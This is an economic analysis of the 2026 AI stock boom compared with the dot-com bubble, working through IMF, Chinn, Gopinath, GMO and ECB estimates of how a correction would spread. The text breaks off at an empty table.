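Adrian and Gourinchas estimated that US shares were overvalued by about half as much as in the dot-com boom, but they wrote in their IMF blog post that a fall in technology shares could still hurt world growth substantially. They gave three reasons. A narrow group of AI-related companies had driven most of the market's rise. Several important AI companies were borrowing but had no listed shares. The US stock market had also grown from 132 percent of GDP in 2001 to 226 percent.

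Gourinchas also gave three reasons at the press conference that morning, but according to the IMF transcript, he left the narrow group of companies out of his list and added the growth in foreign holdings of US shares. Of the four reasons, concentration and hidden debts affect how likely a fall is to spread, while the size of the market and foreign ownership affect how much people lose and in which countries.

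### Concentration and unlisted borrowers

In January 2026 the Magnificent 7 made up 35.7 percent of the S&P 500 and were worth $21.7 trillion, according to economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *What Could Go Wrong?* If their share prices halved and all others held steady, the index would drop about 18 percent. In 2000 the ten largest companies made up about 27 percent of the index, so halving their share prices would have lowered it by only 13 or 14 percent.

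Concentration makes it easier for one piece of bad news to cause a large loss, but it does not increase the harm from a loss of a given size. Shareholders lose as much when seven companies fall by $10 trillion in total as when 500 companies do.

The same few companies also do much of the country's investing. Chinn cites reports of about $665 billion in planned capital spending for 2026, equal to 15.5 percent of all US business investment. If the companies cut those plans by a third, spending would fall by about 0.7 percent of US GDP. Part of that cut would fall on foreign suppliers, chiefly in Asia, so American output would drop by less. For comparison, Doms found that falling technology investment took 0.4 percentage points off US growth in 2001.

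The argument about unlisted companies is harder to assess because Adrian and Gourinchas did not explain why these companies' borrowing could have consequences "that were not seen during the dot-com era". Telecom carriers also borrowed heavily in that era, but the largest had listed shares, whose prices fell for months before the bankruptcies and gave lenders some warning. An unlisted AI developer publishes much less about its finances, and its valuation may change only when it raises money, so its lenders could learn of trouble late.

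According to Chinn, a large fall in share prices would make it harder for AI companies that rely on debt to raise money. If those companies then bought less from their listed suppliers, the suppliers' profits would fall. Those lower profits could justify the lower share prices, even if prices first fell because investors' mood changed.

### The market's size relative to the economy

The growth of the market is the easiest of the reasons to put into numbers. The loss from removing an overvaluation, relative to the economy, is

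loss ÷ GDP = (overvalued part ÷ market value) × (market value ÷ GDP)

Suppose 40 percent of the market's value was excess in the dot-com boom and 20 percent in January 2026. Both percentages are invented, and only their ratio comes from the IMF.

| | Market value to GDP | Assumed excess | Excess relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 132% | 40% | 53% |
| End of 2000 | 147% | 40% | 59% |
| January 2026 | 226% | 20% | 45% |

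Halving the overvaluation, from an assumed 40 percent in 2001 to an assumed 20 percent, reduces the loss by only about a seventh, from 53 to 45 percent of GDP, because the market had grown by 71 percent relative to GDP. Any other pair of percentages in which the second is half the first would give the same proportional reduction.

The choice of 2001, well after the peak, affects the estimate. Using the ratio of 147.4 percent that Knoema, a data aggregator, gives for 2000 shrinks the loss by nearly a quarter, and even that is a year-end figure from nine months after the peak. A market half as overvalued as in 2000 could still lose about three quarters as much relative to the economy.

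The sources may not match exactly. Knoema's figures look like the annual series from the World Federation of Exchanges, which Our World in Data (2026) publishes only up to 2024. Knoema gives 213.1 percent for 2024, so the IMF must have taken its 226 percent from somewhere else or updated the series itself.

A bigger uncertainty is what "half" means. The illustration measures the excess as a share of the market price, but the IMF's valuation model of October 2025 measured overvaluation as a percentage above fair value. If 40 percent of the price is excess, shares cost 67 percent more than they are worth. Half of that is 33 percent above fair value, which makes the excess a quarter of the price. A quarter of a market worth 226 percent of GDP is about 57 percent of GDP, slightly more than in 2001 and slightly less than in 2000. On this reading, the market's growth would have offset nearly all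 the benefit of the smaller overvaluation.

### How a loss on shares reduces spending

Households that lose money on shares cut their spending by much less than they lose. Much of the money is in retirement accounts, and most of it belongs to well-off people who can keep spending as before. Economists usually express this wealth effect as how many cents yearly spending eventually falls for each dollar lost.

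Chinn estimated in Econbrowser's *What If?* that American households held about $51 trillion in shares and mutual funds in mid-2025. A 20 percent fall, as in the illustration above, would cost them about $10 trillion. If they cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, consumption would drop by about $300 billion, or 1 percent of GDP.

Chinn's own estimate assumes that stocks fall 26 percent, which he gives as the drop in the market's value between the last quarters of 2000 and 2001. A fall of that size would cost households $13.3 trillion. He calculates the effect if households cut spending by 5 cents for each dollar lost and if they cut it by 3 cents, and thinks the smaller figure may be more accurate for losses on shares. He expects the effect to take several years.

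Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, is less worried. His *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* starts from a narrower figure of $40 trillion in household shares and supposes that the market's price-earnings ratio falls from 40 to 30, which would cost households $10 trillion. In a separate briefing, he uses a response of only 2 cents on the dollar, which he calls the standard estimate for shares.

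The largest estimates come from Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist who preceded Gourinchas as the IMF's chief economist. She published a calculation in *The Economist* in October 2025, and Chinn wrote his post in reply. That December she discussed it on NPR's The Indicator from Planet Money, in the episode *How to make $35 trillion ... disappear* (2025). According to the episode, a crash like the dot-com one could erase $35 trillion of wealth worldwide. A summary of the episode splits this into $20 trillion for American households and $15 trillion for the rest of the world.

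| Assumed fall | Loss to US households | Spending cut per dollar lost | Fall in US consumption | Effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-earnings ratio drops from 40 to 30 | $10 trillion | 2 cents | about 1% | 0.65% |
| Shares fall 26%, weaker response | $13.3 trillion | 3 cents | 1.9% | about 1.3% |
| Shares fall 26%, stronger response | $13.3 trillion | 5 cents | about 3% | about 2% |
| Repeat of the dot-com crash | $20 trillion | nearly 4 cents (implied) | 3.5% | about 2% |

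These economists disagree less than the range of their estimates suggests, because much of it comes from the size of the fall they assume. Chinn assumes a 26 percent fall, while the S&P 500 lost 49 percent in all after 2000. With a 49 percent fall and the weaker response, his method would give a drop in consumption of about 3.6 percent, almost the same as Gopinath's.

In *The Third Wave*, a speech at an Atlanta Fed conference in May, Gopinath (2026) put the damage from a repeat of the dot-com crash higher, at 2.5 points of US GDP. "We're talking about a recession, just purely coming from a wealth shock," she said.

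The dot-com crash gives some reason to doubt wealth-effect estimates. A 49 percent fall in a market worth 147 percent of GDP is a loss of about 72 percent of GDP. If spending falls by 3 cents for each dollar of lost wealth, this should have reduced spending by roughly 2 percent of GDP, yet the recession was shallow. The losses were spread over two and a half years, house prices kept rising, and the Federal Reserve cut its policy rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001. A wealth-effect estimate leaves out offsetting factors like these. It also leaves out cuts in investment and the jobs that companies shed when their customers spend less, so it could be too high or too low.

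American households are in better shape than before the 2008 crisis, with debts of 67 percent of GDP compared with 97 percent in 2007, according to Gopinath, and banks are stronger too. Bivens notes that about half the wealth lost in 2008 was in housing, where each dollar lost reduces spending at least twice as much as a dollar lost on shares. But it is uncertain how much the government and the Fed could help next time. Federal debt has risen from about 40 percent of GDP before the 2008 crisis to 108 percent, which leaves the government less room to increase spending in a recession. Gopinath also worried that inflation might force the Fed to raise interest rates. If higher rates caused shares to fall, the Fed could not easily cut rates again.

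### Losses to foreign shareholders

Investors outside the United States would bear more of the loss than they used to. According to the US Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026), they owned $19.9 trillion of American shares in June 2025, or 18.3 percent of the total, up from about $3 trillion, or 11 percent, in 2008. Most of the recent growth came from rising prices, which added $2.2 trillion to foreign holdings in the year to June 2025, while purchases added $0.6 trillion.

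Gopinath uses a much larger figure, $41 trillion, or 44 percent of the GDP of all other countries combined, about twice the share before the 2008 crisis. The Treasury counts only portfolio investments, so Gopinath is probably adding direct investment, meaning foreign companies' stakes in businesses they control in the United States. Her estimate of a $15 trillion loss abroad makes sense only with the broader figure, since $15 trillion is three quarters of everything the Treasury counts. But a German carmaker that owns a factory in South Carolina would hardly be poorer if Nvidia's shares fell, so the narrower figure is probably the better guide to the effect on spending.

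With the Treasury's figure, a 20 percent fall in US shares would cost foreign investors about $4 trillion. If, like Americans, they cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by about $120 billion, a little over 0.1 percent of output outside the United States. Europe would suffer more than poorer countries, which own few American shares. A weaker dollar would add to the losses. If shares fell 20 percent and the dollar fell 10 percent against the euro, a European investor would lose 28 percent in euros.

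Foreign investors would bear some of the losses, which would slightly reduce the harm to Americans. Gopinath noted that a fall in US share prices would even improve the country's net international position, the difference between what Americans own abroad and what foreigners own in the United States.

Countries that hold no American shares would still be affected. S&P Global (2025) puts US consumer spending at nearly 20 percent of world GDP, so a 3 percent drop in that spending would directly reduce world demand by about half a percent. Adrian and Gourinchas also expected poorer and heavily indebted countries to face higher borrowing costs, even if they had little to do with technology.

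### Where the IMF's 0.4 percent comes from

In January, Gourinchas and IMF staff most often cited a loss smaller than most of these estimates. In their scenario, a moderate AI correction would reduce global growth in 2026 by 0.4 percentage points, from the forecast 3.3 percent to 2.9 percent.

The scenario dates from a risk assessment that the IMF (2025) published in its October forecast. Three of its economists, Jared Bebee, Dirk Muir and Rafael Portillo, used the Fund's Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal model, which divides the world economy into ten regions. Central banks in the model change interest rates in response to events, and most exchange rates move freely. The economists added several shocks one after another:

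- **Higher US tariffs and disrupted supply chains** lowered world output in 2026 by 0.3 percent.
- **Higher inflation expectations** lowered it by another 0.3 percent.
- **Higher government bond yields and tighter financial conditions** lowered it by 0.6 percent.
- **Weaker foreign demand for US assets** made little difference to the world total, which ended up 1.2 percent below the forecast.

AI shares come into the scenario only as part of the tighter financial conditions. For two years, the gap between companies' borrowing rates and the rate on government debt widens by half a percentage point in advanced economies and China, and by a full point in other emerging markets. US share prices also see a "modest decline", only partly because of a correction in AI shares. The economists did not say how large a decline they assumed.

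Their assessment does not contain the 0.4 percent either. It gives only the combined 0.6 percent for tighter financial conditions and higher government bond yields. IMF staff probably separated the two for the January update, in which case the bond yields would account for the other 0.2 percent.

The economists also did not divide the effect between AI shares and credit, but credit probably accounts for most of it. They attributed the lost output to higher interest rates and borrowing costs, which cut global investment by 3 percent. If the "modest decline" was 10 percent, American households would lose about $5 trillion and spend about $150 billion less, at 3 cents for each dollar lost. That is a little over 0.1 percent of world output, and not all of it would come in the first year. On this rough estimate, the wealth effect of AI shares would explain only about a quarter of the 0.4 percent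 loss in output.

The 0.4 percent is therefore a poor guide to what an AI crash would cost, although news reports often used it as one. IMF staff did not model the dot-com-sized bust they had warned of in the same October forecast. Their January update described further damage, such as a sharp drop in technology investment and equipment that quickly became obsolete, but the scenario had no separate shock for either. Gopinath estimated that a dot-com-sized fall would take 2.5 points off US GDP. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so that loss alone would lower world output by about 0.6 percent. In October 2026, IMF officials still named an AI-related correction among the risks, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

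### The upside of 0.3 percent

Gourinchas set a possible gain against this loss. If AI began to deliver on its promise, world output could be 0.3 percent higher in 2026. The estimate comes from a more optimistic scenario in the October assessment, in which companies invest somewhat more in AI and global productivity rises by an extra 0.8 percent over ten years. The economists described that productivity gain as the lower end of existing estimates.

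An extra 0.8 percent over ten years is less than 0.1 percent a year, so most of the gain in 2026 must come from additional investment and from people spending in anticipation of higher incomes. Gourinchas had warned about this kind of growth in October 2025. Strong growth in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that AI was making workers more productive, since a growing bubble would produce much the same growth.

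The 0.4 percent loss and the 0.3 percent gain are close in size, but the gain lasts longer. In the bad scenario, the tighter financial conditions end after two years. In the good one, productivity keeps rising, and AI eventually adds 1.4 percent to world output. In January, IMF staff estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth over the medium term. After five years, that would leave the world economy between 0.5 and about 4 percent larger than in their forecast.

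## January to September 2026: how economists, investors and central banks responded

Few people responded directly to Gourinchas. Newspapers repeated his comparison with the dot-com boom, but the most detailed judgments over the next eight months came from a veteran investor, an economist at a research firm and five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB). All of them compared the AI boom with the 1990s, and none mentioned Gourinchas or the IMF's estimate that American shares were about half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom.

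### Replies and near-replies

Some of the coverage made the IMF sound more alarmed than it was. The Nation ran the headline *IMF keeps Thailand at 1.6% growth; warns on AI stocks bubble*, although Gourinchas had applied the word "bubble" only to the dot-com era. The article itself described a possible correction.

The Financial Times published *The AI boom is not a bubble* on December 29, 2025, three weeks before Gourinchas's remark. According to the article, valuations might be "spectacular" and a bust could come, but there was "no mania or irrationality". Gourinchas could have agreed with most of this. The article used a stricter test, under which even very expensive shares are not a bubble unless investors are behaving irrationally.

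Four days after Gourinchas's remark, Job-Bazille (2026), head of economic research at the French bank Crédit Agricole, gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Artificial intelligence*, writing that record share prices were "hinting at the formation of a financial bubble" and that its collapse could undermine the financial system.

The clearest direct reply to the IMF came in July from Nick Beams, a Marxist, in the World Socialist Web Site's *A revealing comment from former IMF chief economist* (2026). The IMF's July forecast had described the war in the Middle East and the AI boom as pushing the world economy in opposite directions, and Beams called this "extremely short-sighted." He did not dispute the comparison with 2000, but he argued that AI can repay the trillions invested in it only by eliminating jobs, and that the technology is itself at the center of America's conflict with China.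 The point about jobs matters for profits because many companies will pay for AI mainly to save on wages.

### Grantham's two-standard-deviation test

On January 28, Jeremy Grantham (2026) wrote in *Valuing AI* that the US stock market had been in a bubble for a long time and that prices would eventually return to their historic level. Grantham co-founded the investment firm GMO, which calls any asset a bubble when its inflation-adjusted price is two standard deviations above its long-term trend.

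A standard deviation measures how far the price usually is from the trend. If the trend is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, the bubble starts at 140. If prices followed a bell curve, they would be that high about one year in 44. Real markets don't follow the curve that closely, and a market that is very expensive one year is often still expensive the next.

GMO studied more than 300 such cases across many kinds of assets. In a few, prices never returned to their old trend because the world had changed, as with oil after 1970 and Indian shares after India's economy became more capitalist. In large, developed stock markets, prices had always fallen back to the old trend. Grantham's American examples are the share bubbles of 1929, 1972 and 2000 and the housing bubble of 2006.

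The exception is the market peak of December 2021. Shares fell by about a quarter in 2022, and those of the Magnificent 7 by almost half, but they recovered before falling to the trend. Grantham credits the recovery to ChatGPT, which appeared late that year and gave investors a new reason to buy.

This record is less decisive than the 300 cases suggest. Only three of the named examples are American share bubbles, and the one that broke the pattern was still under way. GMO could be right that the fall has only been delayed, but the test does not show when it will come. The S&P 500 ended 2025 about 44 percent higher than four years earlier, so anyone who sold near the 2021 peak had missed a large gain.

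The test also does not determine the size of the loss, because the trend keeps rising. If a share index stands at 160 and its trend at 100, an immediate return to trend requires a fall of 37.5 percent. If the trend grows 2 percent a year after inflation, it reaches 122 in ten years, and the index would then need to be only 24 percent below 160 to match it. After 24 years the trend itself reaches 160, so the index could return to trend without any fall.

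GMO's test also uses only prices, so higher earnings do not change its result. Adrian and Gourinchas thought shares were less overvalued than in the dot-com boom because companies were earning more, but Grantham argues that investors treat current conditions as permanent and so pay the highest price-earnings ratios when earnings are at a peak. By his figures, the ratio was 21 in October 1929 and 35 in March 2000, when earnings were at record highs, and 7.5 in December 1974, when they were depressed. If he is right, strong profits in 2026 were a reason for more caution.

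### Chancellor's case from earlier manias

Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial speculation, wrote the second half of the GMO paper. He compares AI with manias going back to the British railways of the 1840s and expects most investors to suffer "very large losses".

His best evidence for GMO's approach is a forecast from January 2000. The firm assumed that valuations and profit margins would return to their averages, and predicted that the S&P 500 would lose 1.9 percent a year after inflation over the next decade, or 17 percent in total. The index lost 3.5 percent a year, or 30 percent in total. This was a remarkable forecast, but one success from the top of a bubble does not show how often the same method is too pessimistic.

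Chancellor also writes that AI may prove to be the greatest capital investment bubble ever. That is plausible in dollars, but by his own figures the British railway boom appears larger relative to the economy. Railway investment peaked at around 7 percent of national income, whereas the hyperscalers were spending 1.3 percent of US GDP, with 1.6 percent projected for 2026. Including other companies' spending would raise the AI figure, but that figure would have to more than quadruple to match the railways.

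A more worrying parallel is how badly people can misjudge demand. In 2000 telecom companies justified their cables by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, when it was actually doubling once a year.

Chancellor thought demand for AI was similarly weak, with total revenue of less than $50 billion a year against a trillion dollars or more of investment. That estimate was soon out of date, because Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, though it still made an operating loss.

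The two halves of the paper differ on timing. Grantham looks for a collapse of the most speculative shares, a shift by investors into safer companies and usually a slower rise in the overall market. He wrote that these signs were "not yet evident". Chancellor had a "hunch" that the investment boom was nearly over. He pointed to CoreWeave, whose shares had lost more than half their value, and to the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default, which had risen from 0.4 to 1.4 percent of the amount insured. But on the day GMO published the paper, Meta announced plans for a large increase in capital spending in 2026.

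### Why Cates thought the boom could continue

A day after Grantham, Andy Cates of Haver Analytics wrote that there was "almost certainly" a bubble in parts of the AI industry, but he was much calmer about the consequences. He argued that failed investments become an economic crisis when borrowed money spreads the losses, and that American companies as a group were not running the deep deficit of the dot-com years.

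Gourinchas's argument is about how much harm a fall in share prices would do. It should not reassure shareholders much, because shares can be far too expensive even when companies have no debt.

Cates also thought the boom might have "room to run", because bubbles around important technologies often last longer than skeptics expect. But companies are likely to borrow more the longer a boom lasts, so the low borrowing that made this one look safe may disappear before it ends.

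In an undated briefing, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute also saw little financial fragility. He worried more about households. He thought rising share prices were supporting the economy more than data center spending was, and that this support was even less dependable.

### How investors can lose when the technology works

The essay in EconoFact dates from December 19, 2025, a month before Gourinchas's remark, but it deals with a possibility he only touched on. It draws on canals, railways and the internet to describe three ways a technology boom can disappoint:

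- **Dashed expectations.** The technology takes longer than investors hoped to raise productivity, or something better replaces it. Railways made many American canals redundant within decades. Investment and share prices collapse, and companies that built too much get into financial trouble.
- **A profitability bust.** The technology works, but its makers cannot charge enough to recover their costs. AI companies shrink or merge, while the companies that use AI do well.
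- **A shakeout.** The industry as a whole makes money, but a few winners take most of it. Netscape and MySpace were early leaders of the internet and still lost.

The effect on a pension fund depends heavily on which of these outcomes occurs. In a shakeout, a fund that owns the whole index also owns the winners. In a profitability bust, it loses on chipmakers and cloud companies but gains on the firms that buy from them more cheaply. Those gains would offset less of the loss than they would have in 2000, because AI companies make up much more of the index. Only the first outcome closely resembles the broad slump that the IMF feared.

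The essay advised watching whether AI's adoption and efficiency kept growing quickly, and whether businesses were getting real gains from it. Evidence of business gains was still weak in spring 2026. The IMF's April World Economic Outlook, *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), described adoption as "still modest in many sectors". Gourinchas said the same month that the IMF could not yet see AI's effect on productivity in national statistics.

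### April: a fall in share prices and a warning about banks

By then share prices had fallen around the world because of war in the Middle East, not because of AI. The war broke out at the end of February, and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. Energy prices jumped, and investors expected higher inflation and interest rates. South Korea's main index lost 12 percent in one day. The IMF cut its forecast for global growth in 2026 to 3.1 percent, and said it would have forecast 3.4 percent without the war.

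In January, Gourinchas had warned of a correction if AI fell short of expectations. Oil caused this correction, so it was a poor test of his warning.

By April, Gourinchas had become more pessimistic about AI. On April 14 he told a group of foreign reporters that "the market got ahead of itself" was a possible outcome, according to Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). He said many companies were raising money to compete for the same market, which might have "room for one or two". The rest would "bite the dust", and valuations could then fall massively.

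Companies can overinvest in this way even if they judge the technology correctly. Suppose five companies each consider spending $100 billion to enter a market where two winners will earn $200 billion each. If each company puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent, it expects to earn $120 billion and goes ahead. But only two can win, so together the five spend $500 billion to earn $400 billion. Share prices can rise too high in the same way if investors value every company as a likely winner.

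Gourinchas went on to say that if AI companies had paid for their investments with loans, "then the banks have a problem". In October 2025, as Carrier Management reported, he had expected shareholders to bear the losses, and by January he was worried about rising debt. He now raised the possibility of trouble at the banks, but did not estimate how much they had lent.

### The April stability report

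IMF staff were less worried in the April Global Financial Stability Report (GFSR), writing that the effect of an AI slowdown on financial stability "appears modest currently". They compared the debt, cash and profits of 73 AI-related companies and found that the hyperscalers and chip designers had paid for their investment without weakening their finances much. Power suppliers and smaller data center operators looked more fragile.

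Gourinchas and the staff can both be right, since he described what would happen if companies had borrowed heavily and they described the present. But the staff also identified ways the risk could grow. They cited a projection of $3.4 trillion in AI investment through 2029, about $2.4 trillion of it by the hyperscalers, and doubted that earnings and cash would cover it all. They also estimated from company accounts that the hyperscalers were spreading the cost of their buildings and equipment over about seven years on average, although advanced chips might become obsolete much sooner.

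Banks could also lose money indirectly. Their exposure to investment funds and other nonbanks had grown to nearly 13 percent of world GDP, so a loss at a private credit fund might spread to the bank that lent to it. About a fifth of private credit funds' direct loans had gone to software companies, which might lose business to AI. Those funds could therefore lose money if AI succeeded, a risk that the comparison with the dot-com crash leaves out.

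The staff tried to measure how circular financing had affected share prices. They took seven companies at the center of these deals, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, and removed the part of their returns that followed the whole market. The seven gained about 12 percent on average between early September and the end of December 2025, and the staff attributed 7 percentage points of this to the shares' growing tendency to move together. The estimate deserves some caution, because shares that move together can fall as easily as rise, and it is not obvious why this alone should raise their average return.

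IMF staff were also concerned about leveraged exchange-traded funds, which investors use to multiply a share's daily gains. A fund that aims to double them holds $200 of shares for every $100 its investors put in. If the shares drop 10 percent, the fund has $180 of shares and $80 of its investors' money left. To hold twice its investors' money again, it has to sell $20 of shares that day, in a falling market. The staff found that these funds were associated with larger price swings mainly when markets were already under stress. Chancellor had listed these funds as one of his signs of speculation.

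### A larger loss in the IMF's new scenario

The April World Economic Outlook included a new scenario for an AI disappointment, much more detailed than the one Gourinchas used in January. In it, US shares fall by 20 percent, which IMF staff described as about half the dot-com fall, and shares elsewhere fall by 15 percent.

| Shock | What IMF staff assumed | Effect on world output |
|---|---|---|
| Technology investment falls | Total US investment 3% lower in 2026 | −0.2 to −0.3% in 2026–27 |
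| Shares fall and company borrowing costs rise | US shares down 20%; extra cost of US corporate borrowing up 0.75 points | −0.6 to −0.7% in 2026–27 |
| Long-term government borrowing costs rise | Up 0.3 to 0.5 points in advanced economies, more elsewhere | −0.3% in 2026 |
| Investors want fewer US assets | Dollar falls 6% | About zero |
| All together | | −1.2% in 2026 |

US output would be 1.5 percent lower than in the main forecast, and the euro area's 1 percent lower. The total for the world is three times the 0.4 points in January's scenario, partly because it includes shocks that the January figure left out. January's figure covered only a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter financial conditions. The nearest equivalent in April is the second row, which is roughly one and a half times as large, so the IMF had not tripled its estimate of the harm from an AI correction.

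Staff estimated that the fall in share prices would lead American households to cut their spending by 1 percent of GDP. That looks reasonable, since it matches the rate Menzie Chinn favored, a cut of 3 cents for each dollar lost.

In April, IMF staff still thought faster progress with AI could add about 0.3 percentage points to global growth in the near term. The possible loss, which had been nearly equal to the gain in January, was now four times as large as the gain, although the estimate now also included trouble in the bond market.

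Gourinchas left the IMF in June. In a *New York Times* article the following month, he called wars and tariffs symptoms of a "deeper fragmentation" of the world economy. In its July forecast, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, the IMF warned that AI hype and exuberant markets could "sow the seeds of macro-financial instability". The IMF again warned of a correction in October, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026).

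### The ECB economists' two routes to a correction

By August share prices had recovered, and the US market's cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE) was close to its record high. Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) argued in *The AI boom*, an August 17 post on the ECB's blog, that a correction was likely whether or not the market was in a bubble. The five economists were giving their own views, not the ECB's.

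Andersson and colleagues describe one way a correction could happen even if investors are rational throughout, starting with uncertainty about what a company will be worth. If a young company has a 10 percent chance of being worth $1,000 a share and otherwise fails, a fair price is about $100, even though investors will most likely lose everything. If the potential value doubles to $2,000, the fair price also doubles, but the chance of failure stays the same. A wide range of possible outcomes can therefore justify a price that looks absurd next to current profits. They use this to explain how Nvidia's share price could rise twentyfold from 2022 without anyone being irrational.

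The risk then changes as the technology spreads. While only a few companies depend on it, investors can protect themselves by owning many others. Once the whole economy depends on it, a failure would hurt nearly every company at once, so owning many companies would no longer protect investors. They then demand a higher return for holding shares, so they pay less for the same profits.

A standard formula shows how strong this effect can be:

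share price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate of profit)

Take a profit of $4 a share that grows 4 percent a year, and investors who require a return of 7 percent. The share is worth $4 ÷ 0.03, or about $133. If the required return rises to 9 percent, it is worth $4 ÷ 0.05, or $80. The price drops by 40 percent although profits are exactly as good as everyone expected. Only a profit of $6.67, two thirds higher, would keep the price where it was. (These numbers are invented.)

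Andersson and colleagues accept that profits might grow fast enough to prevent a fall, but say that the higher required return has usually outweighed profit growth in the past. They also describe the familiar route to a fall, in which overconfident investors push prices beyond what profits can justify and then lose confidence, and this fall can be sharper.

The rational explanation for a boom and crash is important to the debate because it doesn't require proof that investors have been foolish, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Andersson and colleagues draw. They take it from Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological revolutions and stock prices* (2009), in which the rise and fall are visible only afterwards. If rational investors could see that a fall was likely, they would sell at once, and the price would already be lower. In that model, people who look back at railways and the internet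 are looking at technologies that did spread through the economy, which nobody could be sure of beforehand. The theory explains why a crash wouldn't prove that there had been a bubble, but it doesn't show that a crash is probable. Andersson and colleagues call a correction likely, even though they acknowledge that the pattern is identifiable only in hindsight.

Their data do not close this gap. The CAPE figures, which start in 1980 for both the United States and the euro area, show that American shares were expensive. The chart of possible booms and busts is an illustration rather than an estimate.

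The data on who would lose are much better. The ECB collects records of the securities that investors hold, and shares inside investment funds could be traced to the funds' owners. This matters because most European investors hold the Magnificent 7 through funds. A household that buys a low-cost fund tracking the world's stock markets may not realize how much of its money is in a few American companies. In the third quarter of 2025, euro area households held about €440 billion in American technology shares. Insurers and pension funds also held large amounts.

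The households' exposure is fairly small on its own. If those shares halved in value, households would lose €220 billion. If they then spent 3 cents less for each euro lost, spending would drop by less than €7 billion, around 0.04 percent of the euro area's yearly output. The authors' warning of "severe consequences" must therefore depend on other channels.

When frightened investors withdraw money, a fund has to sell shares to pay them. It sells the easiest ones to sell first, and if withdrawals continue it has to accept poor prices for the rest, which lowers the fund's value and prompts more withdrawals. European share prices have also tended to follow American ones closely, even though European companies are cheaper and less involved in AI. The IMF's April scenario, which includes weaker trade and higher borrowing costs, suggests these wider effects could be large.

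Andersson and colleagues add that governments and central banks have less room to respond than after the dot-com crash. The US Federal Reserve, for example, cut its rate by 4.75 points in 2001. In April 2026 IMF staff expected the rate to settle at about 3.1 percent by the end of 2027, and a cut of the same size from that level would take it below zero.

### Facts, yardsticks and timing

| | What they looked at | Judgment | Timing |
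|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian and Gourinchas, January | Share prices against an estimate of fair value | About half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom | No date |
| Grantham, January | Share prices against their long-term trend | A bubble | "Sooner or later" |
| Haver Analytics, January | Companies' income against their spending | A bubble in parts of AI, with manageable damage | Could last longer than skeptics expect |
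| EconoFact, December 2025 | Earlier technology booms | Outcomes from a golden era to a serious recession are plausible | No date |
| Andersson and colleagues, August | CAPE, theory and fund holdings | A correction is likely, bubble or not | Impossible to know |

These writers agreed on most of the facts, including that American shares were expensive, that AI had lifted profits and that borrowing was rising. Their most important dispute was over the amount of debt. Chancellor cited a Reuters figure of $625 billion for debt tied to AI and data centers issued in 2025, up from $166 billion in 2023. The IMF put the hyperscalers' bond sales between January 2025 and spring 2026 at more than $100 billion. The larger figure covers many more borrowers and types of loan, and some of it probably replaced older debt. But if most of the $625 billion was new American borrowing, it came to about 2 percent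 of US GDP, several times the pace of the telecom boom. Cates's reassurance would then be out of date, and Gourinchas's April warning about banks would deserve more weight than the IMF staff gave it.

Much of the argument over the word "bubble" was about which measure to use. The same market could be two standard deviations above its trend, modestly above the IMF's estimate of fair value and free of irrational behavior, so Grantham, Gourinchas and the Financial Times did not strictly contradict one another. Their real disagreement was about whether record profits would last. An investor who expected them to last could accept the IMF's estimate, but one who expected margins to return to their old average had good reason to agree with GMO.

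Nobody gave a date for a market fall, so there was almost nothing to dispute about timing. The lack of dates makes the forecasts hard to score, because a fall in 2027 or 2030 would be consistent with nearly all of them. It is a serious problem for investors, who can lose years of gains by selling too early. It matters less to central banks and regulators, who can check what banks have lent to AI companies and make those banks hold more capital without knowing when the market will fall.

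## October to December 2026: the comparison after the IMF's new warnings

Gourinchas had left about four months before the IMF published its next full forecast on October 13, 2026, during its annual meetings in Bangkok. His successor as chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, a London School of Economics professor who had earlier voted on interest rates at the Bank of England, told reporters that a correction in AI-related prices could slow growth and threaten financial stability, according to *国际货币基金组织首席经济学家：全球经济韧性足但仍易受风险影响* (2026), a report from the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社).

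The IMF published its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) the same day. The report singled out an AI-driven correction, a jump in government bond yields, and cyberattacks as three risks that could cause sudden trouble in markets. Two IMF economists explained the choice in a blog post, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026).

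In January, Adrian and Gourinchas found the AI boom less dangerous than the dot-com boom, mainly because companies were earning more and shares were less overpriced. By early December, earnings looked even better than they had expected, but the financing looked worse.

### The October forecast and its AI scenarios

IMF staff expected the world economy to grow 3.1 percent in 2026, slightly more than they had forecast in July, although war in the Middle East had kept oil above $100 a barrel. In *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, Lawder (2026) attributes the improvement largely to AI investment. That investment led the staff to raise their forecasts for countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. Kurtenbach reported that the forecast assumed the boom in AI demand would moderate.

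Growth had become very concentrated, with 32 countries accounting for 95 percent of it, compared with 54 in April. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80 percent higher than a year before. Countries that gain this much from American data centers would also lose a lot if the building stopped. Similarly, in 2001, Taiwan and Singapore, both large exporters of electronics, went into recession along with the United States.

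IMF staff worked through three ways the AI boom could develop, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) that summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. In the best case, AI raises productivity quickly, and growth is strong without much inflation. In the second, AI works but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up, so inflation and interest rates rise before the benefits arrive. In the worst, AI or the profits from it fall far short of expectations and investors lose confidence. Share prices then plunge, American companies invest less, Asian exports suffer and the dollar weakens.

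| IMF forecast | If AI disappoints | If AI does well |
|---|---|---|
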